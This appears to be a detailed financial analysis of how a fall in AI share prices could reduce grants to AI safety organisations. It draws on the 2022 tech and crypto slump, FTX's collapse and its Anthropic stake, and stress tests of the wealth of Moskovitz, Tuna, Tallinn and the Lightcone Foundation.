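The fall on 13 November was specific to AI, or at least to chips. The fall on 19 November was general, with Nike and the health insurer UnitedHealth each losing more than 5%, according to 财联社's *美股收盘* (2026). On 20 November AI was again the main cause. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026) reported that technology companies in the S&P 500 fell 7.1% on average, while makers of everyday consumer goods rose 0.7%. Interest rates on government bonds also fell that day, so higher rates can't explain the losses.

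A regression, which finds the betas that best fit many days of returns, can estimate both risks at once:

Asset's return = constant + market beta × market return + AI beta × (AI basket's return − market return) + unexplained part

Suppose Meta had a market beta of 1.2, an AI beta of 0.5 and a constant of zero. Using the Dow as the market and the chip index as the basket, the formula would predict losses of 2.7% on 19 November and 6.7% on 20 November, both quite close to what happened. For 13 November it would predict a loss of 1.6%, but Meta gained 2.9%. These betas fit the two days when the market did badly but not the day when only chip companies did. One would expect this if Meta's link to AI comes mostly through investors' general mood.

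The choice of market index also affects the answer. The S&P 500 fell 3.7% on 20 November. If technology companies made up about a third of the index, they accounted for 2.4 percentage points of that fall, and the other two thirds fell by about 2% on average. Those two thirds include Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Tesla, which the index puts in other sectors. Anyone who used the S&P 500 as "the market" would therefore count much of an AI sell-off as ordinary market risk and underestimate how far the donors' assets depend on AI.

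Fears about AI can become fears about the whole market within hours. On the morning of 19 November, chip shares rose by as much as 4.7% after Anthropic set its offering price above the expected range. Anthropic's shares then fell from their early high, and the whole market fell with them. Disappointment about Anthropic may have caused the fall, even though the Dow lost nearly as much as the chip index that day. Daily closing prices can show how widely a fall spread, but not where it started.

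Losses can spread when investors sell other assets to raise cash. Gold, usually considered a safe asset, fell 4.6% on 20 November, and David Meger, a metals trader, said some investors were selling it to cover losses on shares. Cryptocurrency holders may have been selling coins for the same reason. If so, an AI crash could lower the value of Tallinn's coins even without a direct connection to AI, because other holders also own technology shares.

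A slump that started with AI could also hurt the wider economy. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tank as AI sell-off deepens ahead of Nvidia earnings* (2026) describes a November speech in which Kevin Warsh, chair of the US Federal Reserve, said the Fed's staff were studying three ways AI could reshape the economy. One was a disappointing payoff that drags down share prices. In that case, AI risk and market risk would be practically the same for the donors, and even Asana would probably suffer.

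The distinction still matters to a donor who wants protection without selling. Put options on a broad index pay out in a general crash but may do little if only AI shares fall. A bet against Nvidia covers more of the AI risk but adds all of Nvidia's other risks. If a donor had bet against Nvidia on Friday 20 November to protect Anthropic shares, the reinstatement of Nvidia's former chief executive the following Monday would have lost them 30% of the amount bet.

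## What happened to safety funding when tech shares and crypto fell in 2022?

The assets behind Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in 2025, lost almost half their value in 2022. It still raised its grants from roughly $400 million to over $650 million, but scaled back its plans for growth. The collapse of the crypto exchange FTX that November hurt AI safety groups more, shutting down a large new funder within days. Falling crypto prices helped expose the fraud at FTX, but the fraud itself was the main reason its grantees went unpaid.

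### How far prices fell

| Asset | Peak | Low | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | about $382, 7 September 2021 | about $89, 3 November 2022 | 77% |
| Asana | about $140, mid-November 2021 | about $13, late December 2022 | about 90% |
| Bitcoin | about $69,000, 10 November 2021 | about $15,500, 21 November 2022 | 78% |
| Ether | about $4,870, 10 November 2021 | about $900, 18 June 2022 | 82% |

These are approximate closing prices for the shares and approximate prices at any hour for the coins. A price that falls 77% has to more than quadruple to recover. Meta's shares did not pass their 2021 peak until January 2024.

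Rising interest rates hurt all four. The US Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero to more than 4% during 2022, which made distant profits less valuable and speculation more expensive. Meta also suffered because Apple had made it harder to track iPhone users for advertising, and because investors disliked how much Meta was spending on virtual reality. Its shares twice fell by about a quarter in a single day, in February and October. In crypto, TerraUSD, a coin that was supposed to stay at one dollar, collapsed in May, and the hedge fund Three Arrows Capital failed soon afterwards.

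Disappointment with AI played no part in the 2022 fall in tech shares and crypto. Meta, bitcoin and ether had already passed their lows when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

### The foundation kept paying

The Good Ventures Foundation's tax returns, as ProPublica summarises them, cover the whole slump:

| Year to June | Gifts received | Investment result | Charitable disbursements | Net assets at year end |
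|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $270m | +$964m | $168m | $4.28bn |
| 2022 | $170m | −$198m | $344m | $3.85bn |
| 2023 | $1,911m | +$314m | $338m | $5.65bn |

Disbursements doubled in the year to June 2022, when the slump began. They fell by less than 2% in the following year, which included the worst months for Meta shares and bitcoin. The investment result is the change in net assets, minus gifts, plus all expenses.

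The foundation's net assets fell by $433 million in the year to June 2022. Less than half of that came from investment losses, as the foundation also spent $235 million more than it received in gifts. Its investments lost about 5%, while the S&P 500 lost about 11%. The true gap may be smaller, because valuations of private companies lag behind the market.

Most of the couple's losses were therefore on shares they had not yet given away. They gave the foundation only $170 million in the year to June 2022, their lowest annual total since the year to June 2013. They gave the $1.91 billion the following year, most of it probably after Meta's shares had begun to recover. So the foundation paid for its grants from its own diversified investments while Meta's shares were low, and the couple replenished it afterwards. Without the new gifts, it would have had about $3.7 billion in June 2023, 13% less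 than two years earlier.

### Smaller plans, larger grants

Open Philanthropy's first public response to the slump was to reduce a planned allocation to global health. In July, Berger and Favaloro (2022) wrote in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022* that its available assets had fallen by about 40% since the end of 2021. They explained that, in principle, it ranks every grant it could make over the next 50 years by the good each would do per dollar, and funds them from the top until the money runs out. The last grant it can afford sets the bar for all the others, so the bar rises when it has less money.

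A higher bar hurts some causes much more than others. Berger and Favaloro compared a charity that hands out bed nets with one that researches malaria treatments, using a scale of good done per dollar. A score of 1,000 means a thousand times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

| | First $10m | Next $10m |
|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | 1,100 | 1,000 |
| Treatment research | 2,000 | 500 |

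If the bar rises from 950 to 1,050, the bed-net charity loses half of its $20 million. The research charity loses nothing, because its first $10 million is far above the bar and its second $10 million was already below it. AI safety grants mostly pay for research and policy work, so on this theory a moderate fall in assets should reduce them less than it reduces global health grants.

The results for 2022 fit the theory. Berger, in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, compared the year's grants with the original goals:

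| | 2021 | Planned for 2022 | Result in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's recommended charities | $300m | $500m | $350m |
| All grants | about $400m | about $800m | over $650m |

The amounts in both rows were about $150 million below plan, which suggests that nearly the whole shortfall came out of funding for GiveWell's charities. The match may be partly coincidence, since the totals are rough and Open Philanthropy doesn't always pay out an allocation in the same year. Grants for AI safety, biosecurity and related work grew in 2022.

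Open Philanthropy also dropped its goal of tripling its 2021 grants to about $1.2 billion by 2025. It gave more than $750 million in 2023, according to its review of that year, and over $1 billion in 2025. That was close to the original goal, although other donors supplied more than $200 million of the 2025 total.

Cutting planned funding can do harm even when grants rise. Berger felt some responsibility for GiveWell's funding gap in 2022, because news of the planned $500 million had led some donors to hold back. In *Organizational Updates* (2022), GiveWell lowered its forecast of funds raised that year from $700–800 million to $500–600 million, mainly because tech shares and cryptocurrency had fallen. GiveWell had raised about that much the year before, but it had since found many more programmes worth funding.

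Other very rich donors cut back in 2022. The largest gave $19 billion less, according to Fortune's *3 philanthropy scholars break down why the world's wealthiest gave* (2023), and one of the scholars, Elizabeth Dale, thought the stock market was probably part of the reason. Moskovitz and Tuna were in a different position because they intended to give away nearly everything and had so far spent slowly. In *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding*, NunoSempere (2022) plotted Open Philanthropy's yearly grants against Bloomberg's estimates of Moskovitz's wealth and found little correlation. This is weak evidence on its own because it rests on a few yearly totals and the estimates left out money already in foundations.

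### What the loss implies about the fortune

The size of the 2022 loss gives a rough idea of how concentrated the couple's assets were before it. Meta's shares fell 64% that year and Asana's just over 80%. If the two holdings together lost 70% and everything else lost 18%, as large American shares did, a total loss of 48% would mean that Meta and Asana made up nearly three fifths of the assets at the end of 2021.

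The fall in Asana's share price may have reduced the money available to Open Philanthropy as much as the fall in Meta's. If Moskovitz owned 90 million Asana shares at the end of 2021, they were worth about $6.7 billion then and about $1.2 billion a year later. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, wrote in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that Meta was a smaller part of the couple's portfolio than some people seemed to assume. The Asana estimate is consistent with his comment, but the loss would have reduced Open Philanthropy's available money only if it counted those shares as available for grants.

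### What FTX promised

Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent supporter of effective altruism, co-founded FTX in 2019 and also owned a crypto trading firm, Alameda Research. In February 2022, FTX's charitable foundation launched the Future Fund, which aimed to improve humanity's long-term prospects and planned to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. At the top of that range, it would have been bigger than Open Philanthropy.

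By late June the Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Only $20 million of this went directly to AI, across 76 projects. ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022) counted $160 million from the fund's staff by 1 September and another $50 million from regrantors, outsiders who had budgets to give away on the fund's behalf. If the $160 million already included the regrantors' money, as the June total did, the $210 million counts some grants twice.

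Accounts of FTX's support for AI safety often use a much larger number. *How FTX's collapse impacts AI* cites a New York Times count of more than $530 million that FTX had given or promised to over 70 AI-related organisations. This includes investments as well as grants, so $500 million of it was almost certainly FTX's stake in Anthropic. That leaves about $30 million for the other organisations, which is in line with the fund's own figures.

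More safety groups relied on FTX than the AI total suggests, because FTX money given for other purposes also reached them. Fortune (2022) listed $13.9 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes the movement that many safety researchers came from, and $15 million for Longview, which passes donations on to other organisations.

### What was a price fall and what was fraud

FTX failed in early November 2022, after a news report showed that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of FTT, a token that FTX had created. White notes that FTT and another token, Serum, made up much of both firms' balance sheets, although few people traded them. Alameda could not have sold its holdings for anything near their quoted value. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, FTX stopped paying them on 8 November, and it filed for bankruptcy three days later.

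A fall in coin prices should not bankrupt an honest exchange. Suppose customers leave 1,000 bitcoins with an exchange when each is worth $69,000. The exchange owes them $69 million and holds coins worth $69 million. If the price falls to $16,000, both amounts fall to $16 million and every customer can still withdraw. Now suppose the exchange has secretly lent half of the coins to a trading firm, which has lost them. After the price falls, the exchange owes $16 million but holds only $8 million. It was already 500 coins short before the fall, but nobody noticed because few customers wanted to withdraw.

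FTX had let Alameda use customers' deposits. The price falls of May and June 2022 made the resulting shortage worse, because lenders wanted their money back from Alameda and its remaining assets were losing value. The falls also made customers and journalists more suspicious. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

Without the fraud, the Future Fund would probably have survived with a smaller budget. Investors valued FTX at $32 billion in January 2022. Shares in Coinbase, a rival exchange, fell 86% that year, and the same fall would have left FTX worth about $4.5 billion. Bankman-Fried's stake of roughly half would have been hard to sell, but still worth about ten times everything the fund had promised. The slump alone might have ended the hope of $1 billion a year, but the fund could probably still have paid the grants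 it had already approved.

### The pause at Open Philanthropy

The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November. They wrote in a letter that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" (quoted in Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, 2022). There doesn't seem to be a public total for the unpaid grants.

Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but on the same day it paused most new commitments for AI risk, biosecurity and the effective altruism community. Karnofsky's reasons were that FTX's former grantees would now apply to Open Philanthropy, its own assets had fallen, and the field was growing. It kept its existing commitments and still made some urgent grants. FTX's collapse clearly triggered the pause, since Open Philanthropy had expanded this work for most of 2022 despite the falling market.

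The pause ended around the turn of the year, after staff had ranked nearly all the grants of the previous 18 months. In January 2023 Open Philanthropy announced that between 40% and 70% of the money in those grants would have met its new bar, and its best guess was 55%. It still expected its total funding for these areas to stay flat or rise, because so many other good projects now lacked a funder.

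A steady total therefore did not protect individual organisations from cuts. On the 55% estimate, a group of grantees that had received $100 million under the old bar would have qualified for only $55 million under the new one. Open Philanthropy could spend the other $45 million on projects that had lost FTX funding, and its yearly total would not fall.

Smaller funders reacted in different ways. Tallinn's programme, SFF, distributed $18.1 million in 2022, only slightly less than the year before. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants to individuals, paused roughly the lowest-rated 40% of the grants that cleared its bar because it was unsure of its future funding. This is one of the few documented cases outside FTX in which the money shortage delayed grants.

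### Claims on money already spent

When a donor's shares fall, grantees keep the money they have already received, but FTX's grantees could not be sure of keeping theirs. US bankruptcy law lets a failed company's estate reclaim some payments from the two years before the bankruptcy, especially those, such as charitable grants, for which an insolvent company got nothing of similar value in return.

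The largest known repayment came from Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and several other projects. Effective Ventures' *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* announced that the charities had paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, all the money they had received from FTX in 2022. In *habryka's quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum, habryka saw a conflict between this figure and a British regulator's report, which gave the amount returned as $4,246,503. The difference is a round $22,540,000, so the British charity probably repaid the smaller amount and the American charity the rest.

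BERI, the Berkeley nonprofit that once handled Tallinn's grants, also returned all its FTX money. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reported that the estate sought a subpoena for information from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that had received at least $6.5 million. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, had received about $4 million and spent almost all of it by the time of the collapse. It offered a large part of what it had left to the estate, which refused.

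For two years, FTX grantees did not know whether the bankruptcy estate would sue them, so a careful organisation had to keep cash in reserve that it could have spent on staff. The deadline for new claims passed in November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Grantees that the estate had not sued by then were probably safe, unless they had agreed to extend the deadline.

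### The Anthropic stake

FTX's most valuable link to AI safety was the stake in Anthropic that it bought for $500 million. Prosecutors alleged that the money came from customers, as Forkast reported, so the shares went to FTX's creditors. The estate sold them in two batches in 2024:

| Sale | Shares | Price per share | Proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | about 29.5m | $30 | $884m |
| About two months later | about 15m | $30 | $452m |
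| Total | about 44.5m | $30 | $1.34bn |

Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* reports that the biggest buyer in March was an investor linked to the Abu Dhabi government, which bought nearly $500 million worth. Bankman-Fried's former employer, the trading firm Jane Street, bought almost $100 million worth. Bitcoinist's *FTX offloads Anthropic shares in $450 million sale* covers the second batch, which later accounts often leave out. For example, Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*, give $884 million as the price of the whole stake, but that sum paid for only about two thirds of it.

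FTX's estate made a profit of $836 million on its Anthropic stake, less than it had hoped. Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024) had suggested the stake was worth well over $2 billion, based on the share of Anthropic that $500 million originally bought. Anthropic had since issued many new shares, which reduced FTX's stake to about 8%. At the reported valuation of $18.4 billion, that was worth about $1.5 billion, so the estate sold at a discount of roughly 10%.

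Those shares would have been worth $43.3 billion at the end of Anthropic's first day of trading in November 2026, according to Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026). That figure implies 445 million shares, ten times the number sold, so Anthropic must have split each old share into ten. The estate's price of $30 a share is equivalent to $3 after the split. At the offering price of $83, the stake would have been worth about $37 billion. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, put the buyers' gain at about $35 billion.

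FTX's $500 million stake is not clearly money that AI safety lost. FTX may not have had that much of its own to invest, and money taken from customers was never available for charity. If FTX had been honest and had bought the same stake with its own money, it could now be one of the field's richest potential donors.

The Anthropic sale, a recovery in crypto prices and the discovery of missing assets all helped to repay those customers. Ayres and Donohue (2024) argued that the estate had enough to repay every creditor in full and that FTX had never really been bankrupt. They were right that the estate would recover a lot of money, but much of it came from price rises after the collapse. In November 2022 customers had the right to withdraw their coins immediately, and FTX couldn't provide them.

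Repayment also didn't restore what customers had owned, because the estate based claims on prices from 11 November 2022 (Fortune, 2025). Someone with one bitcoin on the exchange had a claim of about $17,000, but a bitcoin cost around $96,000 when the main repayments began in February 2025.

### AI helped to end the slump

The donors' wealth recovered quickly, partly because of enthusiasm for AI. Nvidia's shares more than tripled in 2023, which raised the value of the foundation's large holdings of AI shares. Meta's shares nearly tripled, though much of that rise came from cost cuts and better advertising sales. By June 2024 the foundation's net assets were $7.76 billion, about twice as much as two years earlier.

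The 2022 slump is reassuring mainly about short market falls that begin outside AI. Meta's shares were back above their end-of-2021 level within two years, so Open Philanthropy never had to choose between deep cuts and running down its capital. A slump that began with AI could hurt the same shares whose rise restored the donors' wealth in 2023.

Open Philanthropy also had more room to absorb losses in 2022 than it does now. In January 2023 it estimated that it would have to roughly double its spending on AI safety and related areas to use up the capital for that work within about 20 years. Its AI safety commitments have since grown much faster than that, and Tuna says the couple are now close to giving fast enough to run down their fortune.

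## How far would grants fall if AI shares crashed?

If AI shares collapsed while other markets held steady, Moskovitz, Tuna and their foundation would lose roughly 14% to 21% of their combined wealth. A repeat of the 2022 downturn would cost them 27% to 39%. After either loss, they could still pay grants at this year's rate for several years. AI safety groups are now hiring for growth that is less secure, because most of the new money they hope for is still in Anthropic and OpenAI shares.

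### Three cases

To estimate the loss on a fortune, multiply each asset's share of the fortune by its assumed fall and add up the results:

Loss = (share of asset 1 × fall of asset 1) + (share of asset 2 × fall of asset 2) + …

| Assumed fall | Mild fall in AI shares | 2022 again | Collapse of AI shares only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sixteen AI-linked companies on the foundation's 2023 list | 20% | 40% | 70% |
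| Anthropic | 30% | 65% | 80% |
| Meta | 15% | 65% | 30% |
| Asana | 10% | 80% | 0% |
| Other listed shares | 5% | 18% | 0% |
| Private equity, venture capital, hedge funds | 5% | 15% | 14% |
| Bonds, loans, cash and the rest | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Bitcoin and ether | 15% | 65% | 0% |

The 2022 column mostly uses rounded losses for that calendar year. Anthropic had no share price then, so the column assumes it fell as much as Meta. The figures for private funds and for bonds and cash are rough guesses. In the last column, private funds lose 14% on the assumption that a fifth of their money is in AI companies that fall 70%. Meta loses only 30% because it would still have its advertising business. Readers can substitute their own numbers.

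The mild case has more or less happened already. Between 6 October and 20 November 2026, the S&P 500 fell 11.6% and the Nasdaq Composite, a broad index of Nasdaq-listed shares, fell 17.9%, according to Bomey. Prices recovered a little the following week, but Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) reported that both indexes were still heading for their worst November since 2008. On 4 December, Nvidia fell another 7.8% and AMD 8.0%, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026).

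Anthropic's shares started from a very high price, so an 80% fall would be less extreme than it sounds. Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) put the company's value at about 40 times its sales over the previous 12 months. After an 80% fall, investors would still be paying about eight times those sales.

### What each fortune would lose

The weights for the foundation come from Good Ventures Foundation's *Form 990-PF* for the year to June 2023. About 25% of its assets were in the sixteen AI-linked companies, 16% in other shares, 23% in private equity, venture capital and hedge funds, and 36% in everything else. In the collapse case, its loss would be:

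0.25 × 70% + 0.16 × 0% + 0.23 × 14% + 0.36 × 0% = 20.7%

On the foundation's latest known assets of $10.1 billion, that is $2.1 billion. The same method gives the other rows.

| Fortune | Size | Mild | 2022 again | AI collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures Foundation | $10.1bn | 7% | 18% | 21% |
| Moskovitz and Tuna, with a quarter of the 2022 Meta block | $10.2bn | 8% | 37% | 7% |
| Moskovitz and Tuna, with three quarters of it | $10.2bn | 13% | 59% | 22% |
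| Tallinn, mostly crypto | unknown | 17% | 60% | 17% |
| Tallinn, mostly Anthropic | unknown | 25% | 60% | 57% |
| Lightcone Foundation, securities all in bonds | $129m | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| Lightcone Foundation, securities all in AI shares | $129m | 18% | 37% | 63% |

For Moskovitz and Tuna's personal wealth, the test uses Forbes's total, values their Asana shares at $1.2 billion and treats everything outside Meta and Asana as ordinary shares. The two Tallinn rows are invented portfolios, because outsiders don't know his real one. Each has 70% in one of his two big assets, 20% in the other and 10% in start-ups, which are assumed to fall as much as private funds.

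FLI has almost no investments of its own, so the test covers the Lightcone Foundation, which supplies nearly all of FLI's income. The $129 million for Lightcone is its last known assets minus its 2025 grant to FLI, ignoring investment gains and other grants. The rows use Lightcone's asset mix at the end of 2022, when 88% was in publicly traded securities.

Tallinn's split between crypto and Anthropic doesn't affect his loss in a repeat of 2022, because the test assumes both fall 65%. In an AI collapse, he loses either 17% or 57%, depending on which of the two portfolios he holds.

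The least realistic assumption in the third case is that other markets would hold steady. Cryptocurrencies fell with AI shares on the worst days of autumn 2026, and a big loss of wealth would probably hurt other shares too. If everything else also fell as much as it did in 2022, the foundation's loss would rise to 28%. The couple and the foundation together would lose 32% to 44%, not far from the loss Open Philanthropy reported for its available assets in 2022.

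### The unknowns that matter most

The dollar loss depends most on Moskovitz and Tuna's former Anthropic stake, which is now in a nonprofit they haven't named. The stake was worth an estimated $3 billion to $9 billion at the listing price, so an 80% fall would add $2.4 billion to $7.2 billion to the losses above.

A bigger loss doesn't necessarily leave less money for grants, though. Suppose the unnamed nonprofit is the Good Ventures Foundation. The collapse case then looks like this:

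| Anthropic stake | Foundation before | Loss | Loss as a share | Left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10.1bn | $2.1bn | 21% | $8.0bn |
| $3bn | $13.1bn | $4.5bn | 34% | $8.6bn |
| $9bn | $19.1bn | $9.3bn | 49% | $9.8bn |

With the largest stake, the foundation loses about half its assets but still ends up $1.8 billion richer than it would have been with no stake. It is in trouble only if it has already promised grants based on the $9 billion.

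The next biggest unknown depends on the kind of crash. In a repeat of 2022, it is how many Meta shares the couple still hold. Their loss would be $2.3 billion larger if they kept three quarters of their 2022 block than if they kept a quarter. In an AI collapse, it is the proportion of the foundation's assets now in AI shares. If the foundation has since sold bonds to raise that proportion from 25% to 50%, its loss would grow by 17.5 percentage points, or $1.8 billion. Options could increase the loss further. For example, if the foundation had moved a tenth of its assets from bonds into a leveraged AI fund that lost 90%, that would add nine points.

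The effect of a crash in AI shares on Lightcone depends on whether its securities are bonds or shares. The untraced $180 million that left FLI in 2022 is just as important for estimating how far grants would fall.

### Years of spending in reserve

ProPublica lists the foundation's assets at $7.94 billion and its charitable disbursements at $377 million for the year to June 2024. At that rate, the assets would cover about 21 years of spending without new gifts or investment gains. If the assets lost half their value, they would still cover more than ten years, so even a loss that large wouldn't force a cut.

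The foundation's reserve was almost that small in June 2022, at under 12 years, the lowest in any of its tax returns. Disbursements barely fell the following year.

The law would not stop grants from falling either. In the year to June 2023, the foundation paid out $338 million in grants and related costs, $141 million more than the required minimum, so it could have cut this spending by 42% and still met the requirement.

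But the 21-year figure is badly out of date. Smith reported in September that Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026. If Good Ventures supplies four fifths of that, as it did in 2025, it will give about $1.6 billion.

| Basis | Assets | Yearly giving | Years in reserve | Years if assets halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation, year to June 2024 | $7.94bn | $377m | 21 | 11 |
| Foundation, 2025 | $10.1bn | about $800m | 13 | 6 |
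| Foundation, 2026 | $10.1bn | about $1.6bn | 6 | 3 |
| Foundation and the couple's own wealth, 2026 | $20.3bn | about $1.6bn | 13 | 6 |

The last row is the best guide, because the couple have added money to the foundation many times and intend to give away nearly all their wealth. The 2026 rows probably understate the reserve a little, since some of the $2 billion is for grants that Good Ventures will pay over several years. Even so, the reserve has shrunk quickly, more because of faster giving than any fall in the market.

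The foundation also has some protection against having to sell shares when prices are low. In June 2023 it had $812 million in cash and government bonds, enough for more than two years of grants at the rate then, or about six months at the 2026 rate.

Grants already promised are even safer. The foundation's balance sheet that June listed $188 million in grants it had approved but not yet paid, or about seven months of grant payments.

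Tallinn could probably also keep giving for years after a crash. Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders* puts his fortune at about $900 million, which is roughly the 2019 estimate and looks too low now. Even starting from that figure, a 60% loss would leave $360 million, enough for seven years of giving at his 2024 rate.

FLI's reserve would last a much shorter time. Lightcone's $129 million would have covered fewer than three more grants the size of the one it gave FLI in 2025, and only one after a 63% loss. Of the funders tested here, FLI is the one a crash could most easily force to cut grants, unless it can use the untraced money.

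### If donors cut in line with their losses

A large reserve lets donors keep their grants steady, but they may not want to. Suppose a couple plan to spend $20 billion evenly over 15 years, and the money earns 5% a year until they spend it. With W for the wealth, r for the yearly return and N for the number of years:

Yearly grants = W × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−N)

Under the 15-year plan, the donors would give $1.93 billion a year. If a crash takes 30% of their $20 billion, they can keep to the plan by cutting grants 30%, to $1.35 billion a year, or keep giving $1.93 billion a year and run out of money after a little over nine years.

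Donors who think the next few years will decide how AI turns out would probably choose the shorter plan. Tuna seems to lean that way. In her interview with Stanford PACS, she said that she and her colleagues try to "move faster to spend down our resources". In his March 2026 letter, Alexander Berger described Good Ventures as "eager to accelerate their giving". In July he said Coefficient might grow a lot, partly because "we want to spend faster in response to these trends", the Associated Press reported. He was talking about the expected boom in AI philanthropy, before the autumn sell-off. His statements show what Coefficient wants to do in good times, without committing it to anything in a downturn.

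The next table shows how far grants would fall if donors cut them by the same percentage as their losses. It assumes that all of Coefficient's AI safety money comes from the couple and their foundation, and uses SFF's main 2026 round and FLI's 2025 grants.

| Funder | Yearly grants | Mild | 2022 again | AI collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient, AI safety | $1,000m | $75–100m | $275–390m | $140–210m |
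| SFF | $63m | $8–11m | $28–32m | $10–26m |
| FLI | $27m | $0–5m | $2–10m | $0–17m |
| All three | $1,090m | 8–11% | 28–39% | 14–23% |

For Coefficient, these figures are closer to upper limits than forecasts. Its assets fell by almost half in 2022, yet it gave more than the year before. A loss of 14% to 21% would probably slow the growth of its giving and raise the bar for new grants, with little or no fall in the total. The effect of a repeat of 2022 is harder to predict because the couple now spend a much larger share of their wealth each year. A cut of 10% or 20% in AI safety grants would then be plausible, but a halving would be very unlikely unless the couple changed their minds about the cause.

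### Why grants could fall anyway

Donors who budget for money they expect to have can become overcommitted without losing anything they already own. Berger wrote in March that nearly every Coefficient fund had a higher budget for 2026, that the organisation was preparing for even larger growth in 2027 and 2028, and that it hoped to hire about 70 people. Some of its teams were trying to create new organisations that could absorb large sums in those years. These plans make sense if new donors arrive, but a crash would leave the same organisations competing for money from existing donors.

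If 5% of the forecast $40 billion a year went to AI safety, the field would receive $2 billion. An 80% fall in Anthropic and OpenAI shares would cut that to about $400 million, assuming donations fell in proportion to share prices. The $1.6 billion shortfall is almost as much as the $1.85 billion that funders expect to give in 2026, and it could occur without any funder cutting an existing grant.

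Grants that depend on OpenAI's listing are especially vulnerable because the company hasn't gone public yet. It is considering listing in 2027. The Brussels Times, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, nearly 20% below its target. If OpenAI postponed the listing, its foundation would find it harder to turn shares into grants, and staff would have to wait longer to sell shares and donate.

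Berger told Smith that Coefficient had "basically no idea" how large it would become, because Anthropic's donors are individuals who will each make their own decisions. In March he warned that AI grants might not rise dramatically in 2026, but by September Coefficient expected them to almost triple. Since its plans changed that much in six months, Coefficient could probably slow its grantmaking just as fast.

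Funders may also withdraw at the same time. Suppose a charity has three funders, and each has a 20% chance of withdrawing in a given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If the same market crash would make all three withdraw, the chance is 20%. Real funders fall somewhere between these two cases. SFF's main round looks better protected than it did when Tallinn was its only donor, but in a repeat of 2022 he would lose about 60% and Moskovitz could lose well over a third of his personal wealth.

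A post on a forum for effective altruists, *Does EA’s funding base have the wrong correlation structure?*, argues that funders' AI shares would probably crash in the very futures where advanced AI goes badly and safety work most needs donations. It also considers the mission-hedging reply that a crash would more likely mean AI had disappointed.

The events of autumn 2026 count against that reply. The causes Bomey listed included tighter credit, doubts about whether AI spending could last, the scandal at Nvidia and votes for local bans on new data centres. None of these means that AI systems had stopped improving. A serious accident could also bring down AI shares if governments responded by restricting AI companies, and safety groups would then be needed more than ever. But some donors might take any crash as proof that both the risks and the profits had been exaggerated, and lose interest.

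### Which grantees are most exposed

A grantee is most exposed if one funder supplies most of its income, its current grant ends soon and few other donors could replace that funding. Few AI safety groups publish enough information to check all three.

FLI's reliance on Lightcone is the best-documented case of dependence on one funder. FLI's grantees are indirectly exposed, because FLI could cut grants first to protect its staff and campaigns.

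Redwood Research depends heavily on Coefficient, which helped it get started. Resolution is new and has had little time to find other funders. Either group may have other income, but SFF's whole main round for 2026 would replace less than half of Resolution's $160 million from Coefficient.

Coefficient's commitment to Redwood covers two years, and its commitment to Epoch AI covers three. If Coefficient honours them, as Open Philanthropy did with existing commitments in 2022, a crash in early 2027 would affect the two groups' budgets only when the grants came up for renewal. By then share prices might have recovered, as Meta's did within two years of its 2022 fall.

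Smaller grantees have less time before they need new funding. Coefficient's technical AI safety team gave $157 million in 2025 through more than 200 grants, up from $46 million the year before, according to Berger. The average grant was under $800,000. A grant of that size pays for only a few researchers, and many of these projects will need new money within a year or two. Small grants are also the easiest to drop, because a funder can stop renewing them without closing a laboratory.

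A funding cut to the training programme MATS could also affect other organisations. MATS began in 2019 as a side project with a $250,000 grant from Open Philanthropy, and its first cohort under the MATS name had five fellows. It now trains around 100 people at a time, several times a year, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. If Coefficient reduced its support and no one else stepped in, even laboratories with secure funding would have fewer trained people to hire.

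Some of SFF's grantees would also miss out on matching money if other donors gave less. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is especially exposed, because most of what SFF recommended for it in 2025 was a matching pledge.
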